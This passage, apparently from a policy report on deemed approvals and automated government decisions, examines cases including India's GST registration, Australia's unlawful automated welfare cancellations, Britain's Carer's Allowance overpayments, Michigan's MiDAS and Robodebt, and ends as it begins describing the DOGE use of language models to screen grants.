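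Under the notice, he had to appear on 30 July, and the office could decide without him if he did not. On 31 July he wrote on social media that he had handed in all the documents and that the suspension was still in force. "Why auto approved, why suspended", he asked the tax board and GSTN. This account is based on his post and the notice, and does not include the tax office's side. Paliwala also gives the usual limit as three working days, but it had been seven since December 2020.

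The office may have had a good reason to check him, but the only one it gave was that nobody had checked him before. The suspension took effect a week before the date on which he could appear. A business may not make taxable sales while its registration is suspended, so he had to stop selling, possibly with orders to fill, whereas before the automatic approval he had only been waiting for an answer. An office that wants to inspect a business after approving it by silence could visit while the registration stays in force, as envisaged in the 2023 guidelines, and suspend it only if it finds a problem.

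His case also shows why a deemed approval can be worth less to an applicant in practice than in law. If the office can suspend the approval as soon as someone notices the file, a cautious business will not rely on it to sign a lease or hire staff. One case can't show how often this happens.

### Fast approval for low-risk applicants

Since 1 November 2025, many applicants no longer have to wait for an officer. Under Rule 9A, the portal registers a business within three working days if its risk analysis raises no concern. Under Rule 14A, applicants can also be registered within three working days if they verify their identity through Aadhaar and estimate that the tax on their sales to other registered businesses will not exceed 250,000 rupees a month. The GST Council, in which the central and state governments jointly set the tax's rules, expected the simplified scheme to benefit about 96%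 of new applicants.

Like Europe's ETIAS travel authorisation, this is not strictly a default-to-execute procedure, because officers have no period in which to object. For applications that no officer was going to read, the design is more transparent than the seven-day rule, since no one can mistake the result for an officer's decision. It should also free officers to inspect the remaining applicants within 30 days. If they miss that deadline, those applicants will still be registered by default, even though they are now the ones the software classified as risky.

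The limit of 250,000 rupees could reduce the damage from a fake business by capping the tax that its customers can deduct. But the applicant makes the estimate herself, so the limit works only if the portal enforces it afterwards. GSTN has a poor record of enforcing similar limits. Small businesses that file quarterly returns may upload invoices worth up to 5 million rupees in each of the first two months of a quarter, and in 2023–24 the auditor found 121,433 instances of businesses exceeding this limit. GSTN replied that too many checks on the portal could burden the system and annoy users without improving compliance much, and said it was considering warnings. The auditor answered that a warning does not replace enforcement when the law sets an explicit ceiling.

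## Australia's investigation of automatic payment cancellations

In August 2025, Australia's national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that software had unlawfully cancelled the unemployment payments of 964 people. In each case, an official had decided that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing an obligation, but nobody had considered, as the law required, whether cancelling the payment was the right response.

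The cancellations took place under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the government introduced in July 2018. It penalises job seekers who repeatedly fail to do what their benefits require, such as attending appointments and applying for a set number of jobs. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and the agency Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Private companies known as providers help job seekers find work and report those who miss an obligation. A large computer system automates most of the process. The ordinary payment in 2025 was between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978, so few recipients could easily go without a payment.

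### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Suppose a job seeker with a clean record misses an appointment. Her provider decides whether she had a valid reason, such as illness or homelessness. She has five business days to give a reason or to "reconnect" by doing what the provider asks, according to a second report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025). If she does neither, her payment stops. She also receives a demerit if she had no valid reason.

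After three demerits, the provider interviews her to check whether her obligations are suitable. After five demerits in six months, a Services Australia official makes a similar assessment. If the official finds she cannot meet the obligations, her demerits return to zero. Otherwise she enters the "Penalty Zone". Missing a job interview can bring forward either check.

If a recipient in the Penalty Zone misses another obligation, the system immediately suspends her payment. She gets it back when she reconnects or the provider records a valid reason. A Services Australia official separately investigates whether she had a reasonable excuse. If she had none, she loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. For the third, the system cancels her payment under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. She then has to wait four weeks and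 apply again.

The system can also cancel her payment under section 42AM, without any such investigation, if she does not reconnect within four weeks of receiving notice that she must.

| Step | Who could stop it once the provider had reported a failure | Time to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension before the Penalty Zone | The job seeker, by reconnecting, or the provider, by accepting her reason | 5 business days |
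| Suspension in the Penalty Zone | Nobody, though an automatic check could reject the report | None |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment | The official investigating the failure | Until the official recorded a finding |
| Cancellation for a third failure, section 42AF(2) | The official investigating the failure | Until the official recorded a finding |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting, section 42AM | The job seeker, by reconnecting | 4 weeks |

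The automatic check compares each reported failure with the person's record and rejects it if, for example, they were exempt that day. It cannot take unrecorded illnesses into account.

The suspension after five business days' notice is the closest of these steps to a decision that takes effect unless an official objects, but it depends mainly on what the job seeker does. Her provider could accept a reason during the five days, but would seldom know of one unless she gave it. The cancellation after four weeks depends even more clearly on her not responding. The Ombudsman does not describe any requirement for an official to look at her file before the four weeks ran out.

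In the 964 cancellations, by contrast, an official had to investigate whether the recipient had an excuse before anything happened, so the procedure was approve-first on that question. But once the official recorded that there was no excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately, with no objection window and no step at which the official decided whether to cancel.

### "Must" becomes "may"

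Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) required the authorities to apply the penalty if a person had persistently missed obligations and had no reasonable excuse. Automatic cancellation suited that law, because an official who had found no excuse had nothing left to decide. On 8 April 2022, an amendment replaced "must" with "may" in the section. Officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanation to Parliament gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

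The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies changed neither the software nor the officials' procedure. Officials did not consider the new question, and the system kept cancelling payments as soon as they recorded a failure. Correcting the software alone would not have been enough, because the officials also needed to know that they had a choice.

The department replied that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, and that Parliament had been told this in the explanation of the amendment. This accounts for the mistake but is a weak defence, because according to the same explanation, officials could spare someone whenever the penalty was "not the appropriate response". The finding that the cancellations were unlawful is the Ombudsman's opinion, not a court ruling, but both agencies accepted the recommendations he based on it, and the department has paid compensation.

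Section 6A of the same act also allows the Secretary, who heads the department, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. A job seeker should therefore be able to appeal against an automatic cancellation without proving that any official thought about it, which avoids the difficulty over the tax office's letter in *Pintarich*.

Section 6A makes the Secretary responsible for an automatic decision but does not make the decision lawful. If an official must consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payment, a program acting in the Secretary's name presumably cannot skip that step. The courts have not settled whether a program could ever exercise such a discretion, according to the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, which advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one. The question did not arise in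 the 964 cases, because the program did not weigh anyone's circumstances.

### Several faults, counted separately

Press reports have combined figures for different faults. Information Age, for example, reported that the department had illegally cancelled the benefits of 1,009 people, a total that combines groups of 964 and 45. The 964 people received 985 cancellations under section 42AF(2) between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, which were unlawful because nobody had considered the people's circumstances. The other 45 lost their payments under section 42AM because the system kept cancelling payments after the Secretary had decided to pause cancellations.

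Other faults wrongly put people in the Penalty Zone or kept them there too long. The department's programmers found the first in April 2020, almost two years after it began, and a second in June 2021. Together these affected 1,165 people. The department's repairs, released in August and September 2023, caused a third fault, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. A fourth had existed since 2018 and put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their obligations. These figures total 1,326 people, though some may be counted twice. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that the department repaid more than A$1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such faults.

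The department found a fifth fault in September 2024. Job seekers had 28 days to reconnect from the notice that they had to do so, but the system counted from the earlier notice that they had missed an obligation. This gave them two fewer days, so someone who reconnected on the 27th day after the notice to reconnect could find that the system had already cancelled their payment.

### Why the quality checks found nothing

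The agencies nearly noticed the legal problem a year before the law changed. In April 2021 the department sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, the department wrote that the bill was intended to support existing processes, not change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again before the government introduced the bill a month later.

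The department's policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The department later told the Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions", although the decisions it applied to were already automated.

Once the law was in force, both agencies' quality checks relied on the mistaken assumption that automatic cancellation was lawful. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation and policy supported its decisions, but it did so under the same assumption. Its team that investigated serious harm to individual customers looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation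 that followed the usual procedure was unlikely to show any.

A planted test case could have exposed the fault, for example one about a made-up job seeker who had no excuse but whose payment there was no point in cancelling. An official who tried to record that she had no excuse without cancelling her payment would have found that the system did not allow it, even though Parliament had given officials that choice.

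### Ten months from the warning to the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. By then the system had been cancelling payments unlawfully for about 17 months. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on the problem. It received a draft in March 2024, paused cancellations under section 42AF(2) on 4 July and received the final advice in September. If cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice.

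The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused cancellations as soon as the lawyers raised the problem, but concluded that the department knew enough in March to act. He criticised it for leaving job seekers to bear the risk. The criticism is fair, because a needless pause would only have delayed some penalties, while each further unlawful cancellation took four weeks' income from someone already poor.

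The department did not announce the pause in July. Its officials briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and the next day it mentioned the pause in a data publication. The Ombudsman opened his investigation on 4 February 2025. Three weeks later, the Secretary told a Senate committee that the fault might have affected 964 people.

Some job seekers received misleading letters during the pause. In one, dated 7 February 2025, Services Australia warned that it might cancel the recipient's payment after another failure, although the department had stopped such cancellations months earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in December 2025 that the department was keeping the pause in place manually, so preventing cancellations still depended on staff.

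The department extended the pause in stages, though most suspensions continued. On 24 September 2024 it stopped cancellations for not reconnecting. In March 2025 it stopped the one-week and two-week penalties, along with cancellations for people who had lost a job through their own behaviour.

### The recommendations and the missing safeguards

In the first report, the Ombudsman recommended that the department keep section 42AF(2) cancellations on hold until it had corrected the errors and could ensure that future ones would be lawful. He also asked the agencies to write a short guide to who must check automated systems when legislation changes, to train staff in administrative law every year, and to keep checking that the framework complied with the law. His other recommendations included a plan for finding and correcting large errors, and quicker warnings to his office.

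The department accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the Secretary promised not to resume reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful.

One recommendation was for the Secretary to issue a "digital protections framework", which the 2022 amendment already required. The framework would be a set of binding rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility in online employment services. The department drafted one in 2022 and 2023, then put it aside to keep it consistent with wider government work on automation that followed the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier welfare scheme. The Ombudsman replied that the Secretary could have issued the rules and revised them later. He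 was right that temporary rules would have been better than none, especially as penalties continued throughout the delay.

A June 2025 review of the computer system by the consultancy Deloitte suggested that the problem went well beyond one amendment. Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. The firm could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

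### How often officials rejected a reported failure

According to the second report, between April 2022 and July 2024 Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone. It rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after speaking to the job seeker. The two most common reasons, each accounting for 21% of rejections, were a medical condition and confusion about the obligation, such as turning up on the wrong day.

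This is far higher than the override rates for the three European tools, but the Australian officials were reviewing a provider's report rather than a computer's prediction, and they could ask the person what had happened. The figure suggests that a conversation can reveal mistakes that aren't visible in the file.

In the Penalty Zone, the system suspended the payment before the conversation took place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called immediate suspension unfair and "effectively a default process", partly because a person without money is less able to contest a penalty. He recommended that the agencies review it and ideally give people in the Penalty Zone the same five days as everyone else. The extra time would help those who could explain themselves quickly, but some people might still miss the notice.

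Services Australia marked the recommendation as "not accepted", saying the decision was the department's. The department accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department", according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The recommendation was to review the process, so accepting it did not commit the department to allowing the five days.

Earlier checks also depended heavily on what job seekers said. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the people it assessed before the Penalty Zone could not meet their obligations. In 60% of these cases, the main reason was information that the person had not disclosed before, or at least that the provider had not recorded. Services Australia objected that the Ombudsman's draft gave too little weight to the many opportunities people had to explain themselves before a cancellation.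 But these opportunities help people less if they do not know which facts matter or find it hard to discuss them with a stranger. About a quarter of the 964 people had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, compared with an average of 16% of those using the providers' services.

The letters gave people little help in contesting a decision. In its template cancellation letter, Services Australia told people that they had no reasonable excuse but did not explain why, and it mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the official did not mention that right.

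### Compensation that depended on a reply

The department reviewed all 985 cancellations and at first recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records. It invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and the department recommended payment for 37 of them. It recommended payment for another 11 people after checking its records again. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people and had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. This is roughly the four weeks' income that a person lost when their payment was cancelled.

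Most of the 361 would again get nothing unless they responded. Some may have moved, and others would have had trouble finding evidence from three years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the error but left job seekers to do much of the work of correcting it. He also objected that people had to make a separate claim for losses beyond the missed payments, such as the cost of borrowing money. Nobody had made such a claim by December 2025.

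The department reasoned that some of the 964 people would have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, so it planned to compensate only the others. The Ombudsman answered that everyone in the group had their payments cancelled unlawfully, even if a lawful decision would have had the same result. By the department's own test, about two-thirds of the people should have kept their payments. This estimate is rough because reviewers judged old cases from incomplete records, but it suggests that considering people's circumstances would often have changed the outcome.

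### The much larger number of people who did not reconnect

The 964 are a small share of the people whose payments the framework stopped. In the 2023–24 financial year, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 job seekers, 6,895 of whom later received a financial penalty. Suspensions remained common during the investigation. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025), which had complained to the Ombudsman in December 2024, counted a million suspensions in the year before the second report.

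Cancellations for not reconnecting were also far more common than those for a third failure. In a joint statement with four other groups, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says that the rules later restored led to more than 80,000 cancellations in the year before the pause. That is roughly 180 times the yearly number under section 42AF(2). Some of these people had presumably found work and no longer needed the payment. Others may have been ill or never seen the notice, and a computer that only counts days cannot distinguish between these groups.

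The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) cites an estimate that about 310,000 people unlawfully lost payments between 2020 and 2024. The estimate comes from Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group and network of legal centres, and is not an official finding. The Ombudsman noted concerns about the lawfulness of section 42AM cancellations but did not investigate them in either report. He said the agencies should apply his recommendations when compensating anyone affected.

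### Automatic cancellations return

DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026) announced that the paused penalties would return in stages. During this period, Garbutt-Young's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* reported that the computer system would be offline for several months for a major upgrade, but the Antipoverty Centre and its partners say that suspensions continued throughout.

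On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. It expects to restore the remaining penalties in early 2027, including cancellations for a third failure, the kind that affected the 964.

The department therefore first restored the type of cancellation that depends most on a job seeker not responding. This type may be easier to automate lawfully than one that requires an official to weigh someone's circumstances, but only if people receive the notice and can respond in time. The Antipoverty Centre and its partners say that callers to the national helpline routinely wait more than three hours for help with unfair penalties, and that the department has not shown how its new processes prevent unlawful decisions. In the same statement,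 ACOSS's chief executive said the digital protections framework was still not in place, more than four years after Parliament required it.

The department plans to make its procedures and software comply with the law, but the obligations and penalties themselves remain. A wider reform could change them. In May 2026 the government announced an employment service with three streams for people with different needs. The Centre for Policy Development, a policy institute, supports the reform in *CPD welcomes major reforms to Australia's employment services* but argues that the harsh penalties do far more harm than good. The government still has to consult on the final design.

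## Errors that grew because nobody acted on them

When Australia's employment software unlawfully cancelled a job seeker's payment, the person usually lost about four weeks' income. But in three other benefit programmes, the harm kept growing until somebody corrected the mistake. Britain kept paying Carer's Allowance to carers who had earned too much, although officials held data that could have revealed the overpayments. In Michigan's MiDAS system and Australia's Robodebt scheme, software could create a debt when a person did not answer in time.

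### Carer's Allowance: payments that ran on

Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. In 2024–25 it was £81.90 a week, and a carer could earn up to £151 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole allowance for that week. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid the allowance to about 902,000 carers in 2023–24, according to *Carer's Allowance* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The DWP keeps paying each carer until it learns that their circumstances have changed.

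Since 2018, DWP has received an automatic alert when payroll data from the tax authority show that a carer has earned more than the limit. There were about 1.9 million alerts in 2022–23. DWP prioritised 386,000 of them, which it grouped by carer into 107,500 cases. Staff investigated 50,000 of these cases (47%) and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600. The share of cases investigated was only 9% in 2018–19 and stayed at about half from 2020 to 2024.

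If nobody investigated a Carer's Allowance case within 187 days, the computer deleted it. A carer who had been over the earnings limit throughout that time would still owe 26 weeks' allowance, or about £2,130, after the deletion. Sayce's government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) explains that a caseworker who opened an alert could examine earnings as far back as 2019. Each new alert about the same carer restarted the 187 days. Sayce heard of one alert that had waited more than five years.

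The government's internal auditors concluded in July 2024 that DWP left half the alerts unread because it could meet its savings target without reading them, the National Audit Office reports. The business case, which the Treasury approved, provided money and staff for about half the alerts. DWP estimates that each pound it spent on investigations in 2023–24 saved £15.71. Checking more alerts would probably have saved more than it cost, but the savings would have gone to the national benefits budget, while DWP would have had to take the extra staff from other work.

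When DWP staff processed 76% of alerts in 2024–25, Sayce found that the proportion of investigations with an overpayment stayed about the same. That proportion should have fallen if DWP had previously been selecting the most promising alerts. The selection also did not take into account how far a carer's pay exceeded the limit. If the unread cases of 2022–23 were like those that staff investigated, about 14,000 of them contained an overpayment.

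From 2019 to 2024, DWP detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five of the claimants who combined caring with paid work. In February 2025, about 86,900 people still owed money from such overpayments. The National Audit Office puts the average new overpayment at £988 in 2023–24, down from £1,471 four years earlier, which suggests that DWP was finding them sooner. Two-thirds of overpayments were for £1,000 or less, but 339 were for more than £10,000. Including debts with other causes, 136,730 people owed £251.7 million, or about £1,840 each.

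A growing debt could also bring penalties. Staff could add a £50 civil penalty if a carer had no reasonable excuse for failing to report a change. Sayce heard that from around 2017 staff applied it unless they found mitigating grounds, although the law and DWP's guidance required them to consider each case. An overpayment of £5,000, which a carer could reach in about 14 months, was one of the grounds on which DWP would normally refer a suspected fraud to prosecutors. The longer DWP left an alert unread, the more serious the carer's case would look. Few carers were prosecuted, however, and DWP's referrals fell from 246 in 2018–19 to 54 in 2023–24.

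DWP's main defence is that the law requires claimants to report changes promptly, and that it tells them so on its forms, on its website and in yearly letters. The alerts were a backup in case a carer did not report. This is a good answer to someone who starts a full-time job and tells nobody, but not to a carer whose hours vary from week to week. DWP could average such earnings over a longer period, but Sayce found that its guidance on averaging did not follow the regulations, and that carers had no way of knowing what to report. Some told the officials who ran another benefit, Universal Credit, and assumed that DWP would pass the information on, but this did not legally count as reporting the change.

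Carers' duty to report their earnings does not explain why a debt of a few hundred pounds grew to several thousand when DWP already held the earnings data. In 2019 its most senior official told MPs that the new system would "give that alert straight away". But the alert went to DWP rather than to the carer, who could have reduced her hours or stopped claiming. DWP tried telling carers directly between July and September 2024. It sent just over 3,500 text messages, received nearly 2,000 replies and identified some 2,500 overpayments, according to the National Audit Office.

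Sir Peter Schofield, the department's permanent secretary, later gave MPs a second defence, in evidence published by UK Parliament: "we were only funded for 50%, and we were doing 50%." He said overpayments due to earnings had fallen dramatically in that time, but admitted that the guidance on fluctuating earnings had been wrong. The lack of money explains what his staff did, but not why the department had asked for only enough to meet a savings target.

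### What the British government has done since

The government now pays for staff to check every new alert and clear the backlog. It published its response to the Sayce review in November 2025, and assured carers in *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance* that the issue "doesn't affect many cases". By April 2026 it had accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations at least in part and made about half of the changes, according to the ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026).

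On 13 April 2026, DWP began reassessing more than 200,000 cases from the ten years when the faulty guidance was in force. It expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, and has £75 million for the work until 2029. The exercise covers mistakes in averaging, so it seems unlikely to help carers whose pay was steadily over the limit and whose debts grew only because nobody read the alerts.

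DWP kept demanding repayment in the months before the reassessment began. The Work and Pensions Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the department, asked why DWP had not paused demands it might later have to cancel. Carers in hardship can ask DWP to waive a debt, but it received only 18 requests in 2025–26 and approved three, according to a minister's written answer in September (UK Parliament, *Carer's Allowance*, 2026).

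Most carers do not have to do anything to have their cases reassessed, because DWP already has the information it needs. A minister repeated this on 19 October 2026 in another written answer, UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026), but did not say how many cases staff had finished. Reassessing cases without requiring carers to act is fairer than Australia's compensation for unlawful cancellations, which many people could get only by replying to a letter. But DWP no longer holds the data for some older cases, and those carers will have to register through an online form that DWP hopes to open in late 2026.

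The government also plans to end the rule under which a carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole week's allowance. A gradual reduction will replace it in England and Wales from 2030–31, according to *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* (Lanyon, 2026). An unread alert would then usually lead to a smaller debt, because a carer slightly over the limit would owe only part of each payment.

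### MiDAS: fraud findings without an answer

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared what people reported when claiming unemployment benefits with other records, such as employers' wage reports. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information.

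In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations about a program used to detect benefit fraud. The program sent people questionnaires and gave them ten days to reply. If a person did not reply, the program found that she had committed fraud, and no official had to agree. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. The claimants also alleged that the program spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month period, so that she could appear to have earned money in weeks when she had earned none.

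After a fraud finding, the agency reclaimed the benefit and could add a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest at 12% a year. If the program recorded a $1,000 benefit as fraud, the recipient could owe $5,000 before interest. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds, and she might not learn of the finding until then.

The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from the state's own review of some of the cases. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The computer had decided the reviewed cases by itself, and they were not a random sample, so the rate should not be applied to all 53,633.

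The agency then reviewed other cases, in which staff apparently had some part. By May 2017 it had reversed the fraud findings in about 47.5% of those it had examined that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The lower figure suggests that staff may have stopped some mistakes, though these cases may also have been of a different kind.

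By the final count in August 2017, the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which a person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and it had reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some of the people whose cases were reversed may still have received too much in benefits by mistake, since a reversal meant only that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. But the review is unusually direct evidence that failing to appeal is not an admission of fraud, since most of these people had not committed it.

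The results of appeals were an earlier sign that something was wrong. The state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But a successful appeal corrected only that person's case, and the program went on treating everyone else the same way. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The number of appeals therefore understated the number of mistakes.

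Another warning was the agency's fund for penalties and interest, which grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to figures from the legislature's fiscal staff reported by MIRS News Service. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained suggest that a fault in importing data explains many of the cases. Because of this fault, the system often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A manager who trusted the software could have mistaken the fund's growth for proof that it was catching more fraud.

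In 2015 Michigan began requiring employees to review and issue fraud findings, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The state's unemployment agency later said that it had confirmed about half of the cases it reviewed in early 2017, and that it had examined its whole operation under new leaders. The agency also said it had refunded more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It promised to delay collection during appeals, which helps only people who appeal.

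The state's lawyers also relied on a missed deadline in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action by people whose money the state had taken. They argued that the claimants had given notice of their case too late. Michigan's Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, holding that the time limit ran from when the state took the money, not when it sent the fraud notice. In 2022 the court held that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million to settle the case.

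### Robodebt: an average became a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), traced how officials and ministers set it up and kept it going despite warnings.

The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients reported every fortnight with tax office figures from employers, which often covered a whole year. Recipients reported fortnightly because the law based each fortnight's payment on what they had earned in it. If the two records did not match and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the job or the year and recalculated the recipient's payments.

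Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and lives on benefits until June. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Dividing her wages by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported nothing. The department then asks her to repay benefits to which she was entitled.

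Before Robodebt, an official who noticed such a discrepancy would usually investigate it and could require the employer to provide payslips. The scheme moved this work to recipients, who had to go online, at first usually within 21 days, and enter their fortnightly earnings from several years before. If they did not respond, or confirmed the annual figure, the department based the debt on their average income. Some letters went to old addresses, and the early ones did not clearly explain this averaging. Many people no longer had their payslips, and some former employers had closed.

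Because officials no longer collected the evidence, the department could pursue far more people. It had been carrying out about 20,000 reviews a year, and by late 2016 it was starting roughly that many every week. It could add a 10% fee to a debt, take the person's tax refund and pass the case to a private debt collector.

The most important warning came in 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that using averaged income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal to cabinet in early 2015 did not mention this problem and indicated that the law did not need to change. The Royal Commission concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent because the promised savings depended on averaging.

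Later warnings also failed to stop the errors. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the cases never reached the level at which the tribunal published its decisions, and the software continued to average other people's incomes. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department that year to explain how the scheme was producing false debts. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the Department of Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but officials left the advice in draft. The Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he investigated the scheme in 2017.

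In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. When the court approved a class settlement in 2021, it recorded that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded what it had collected and paid another A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

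The departments had defended the scheme by arguing that recipients were legally obliged to report their income correctly, that they had an opportunity to correct the figures, and that officials had averaged incomes long before 2015. Each argument had some merit. A mismatch with tax records was a fair reason to ask questions, and some recipients really had been overpaid. But the Royal Commission found that the earlier use of averaging had been more limited, and that officials had examined the cases. The duty to report also could not make up for missing evidence. A person who had reported her income correctly every fortnight could still receive a debt if she didn't answer a letter years later, because the department then relied on the average.

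### An official's silence and a citizen's silence

| | Carer's Allowance | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose silence mattered | Officials who did not read the alert | The claimant | The recipient |
| When it took effect | Every week that the carer was over the limit | After 10 days | At first usually after 21 days |
| Result | Payments continued and had to be repaid | A finding of fraud, with a penalty | A debt based on an average |
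| What looked like success | Savings above target | Rising income from penalties | Savings promised in the budget |

In the worked calculation, an office with too many files did better by continuing to pay a benefit than by cutting it without reading the file, because it could recover most of an overpayment later. The calculation leaves out the harm to claimants, which can be great even when the office loses little by the delay. Under Carer's Allowance, for example, a carer's debt grows until someone reviews her case, and she may be unable to repay money she has already spent.

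Stopping the allowance automatically after each alert would have been worse. In three-quarters of the British investigations in 2022–23, officials neither detected nor prevented an overpayment. In some of those cases they had already dealt with the problem, but in others the carer's expenses brought her back under the limit. A program that treated every alert as proof would have repeated Michigan's and Australia's mistake. Sending the alert to the carer at once avoids both problems, provided that her payments continue if she does not answer and an official then reads the case.

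A time limit on recovery would put some of the cost of delay on the authority. For example, if DWP could reclaim only the first eight weeks of overpayments after it received an alert, a carer on £81.90 a week would owe at most £655 for the time after the alert, however long it went unread. Taxpayers would lose money, and the rule would need an exception for fraud because a few people might deliberately say nothing. The limit would also give DWP a reason to read the alerts, which its savings target did not.

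In Michigan and Australia, the authorities treated a person's failure to answer as a substitute for evidence they should have found themselves. An official who had to approve each debt might have asked for a payslip, or might have accepted the computer's figure, as many officials in the experiments did. Requiring approval would at least have limited the number of debts to what staff could process, slowing the harm while appeals and legal warnings accumulated.

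All three authorities eventually had to review old cases themselves, including those of people who had never complained. Michigan's review of cases that nobody had appealed found tens of thousands of mistakes. The British carers whose records DWP has deleted will not get a review unless they hear about the online form and fill it in.

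## Court and press records of AI-screened cancellations in the United States

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created that January to cut spending, used AI language models to help choose grants and contracts to cancel at two agencies. These were the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, books, archives and exhibitions, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. Neither agency is known to have had a rule that a grant or contract would end unless an official objected. But officials who wanted to keep one had to object quickly, and those in charge did not always heed them.

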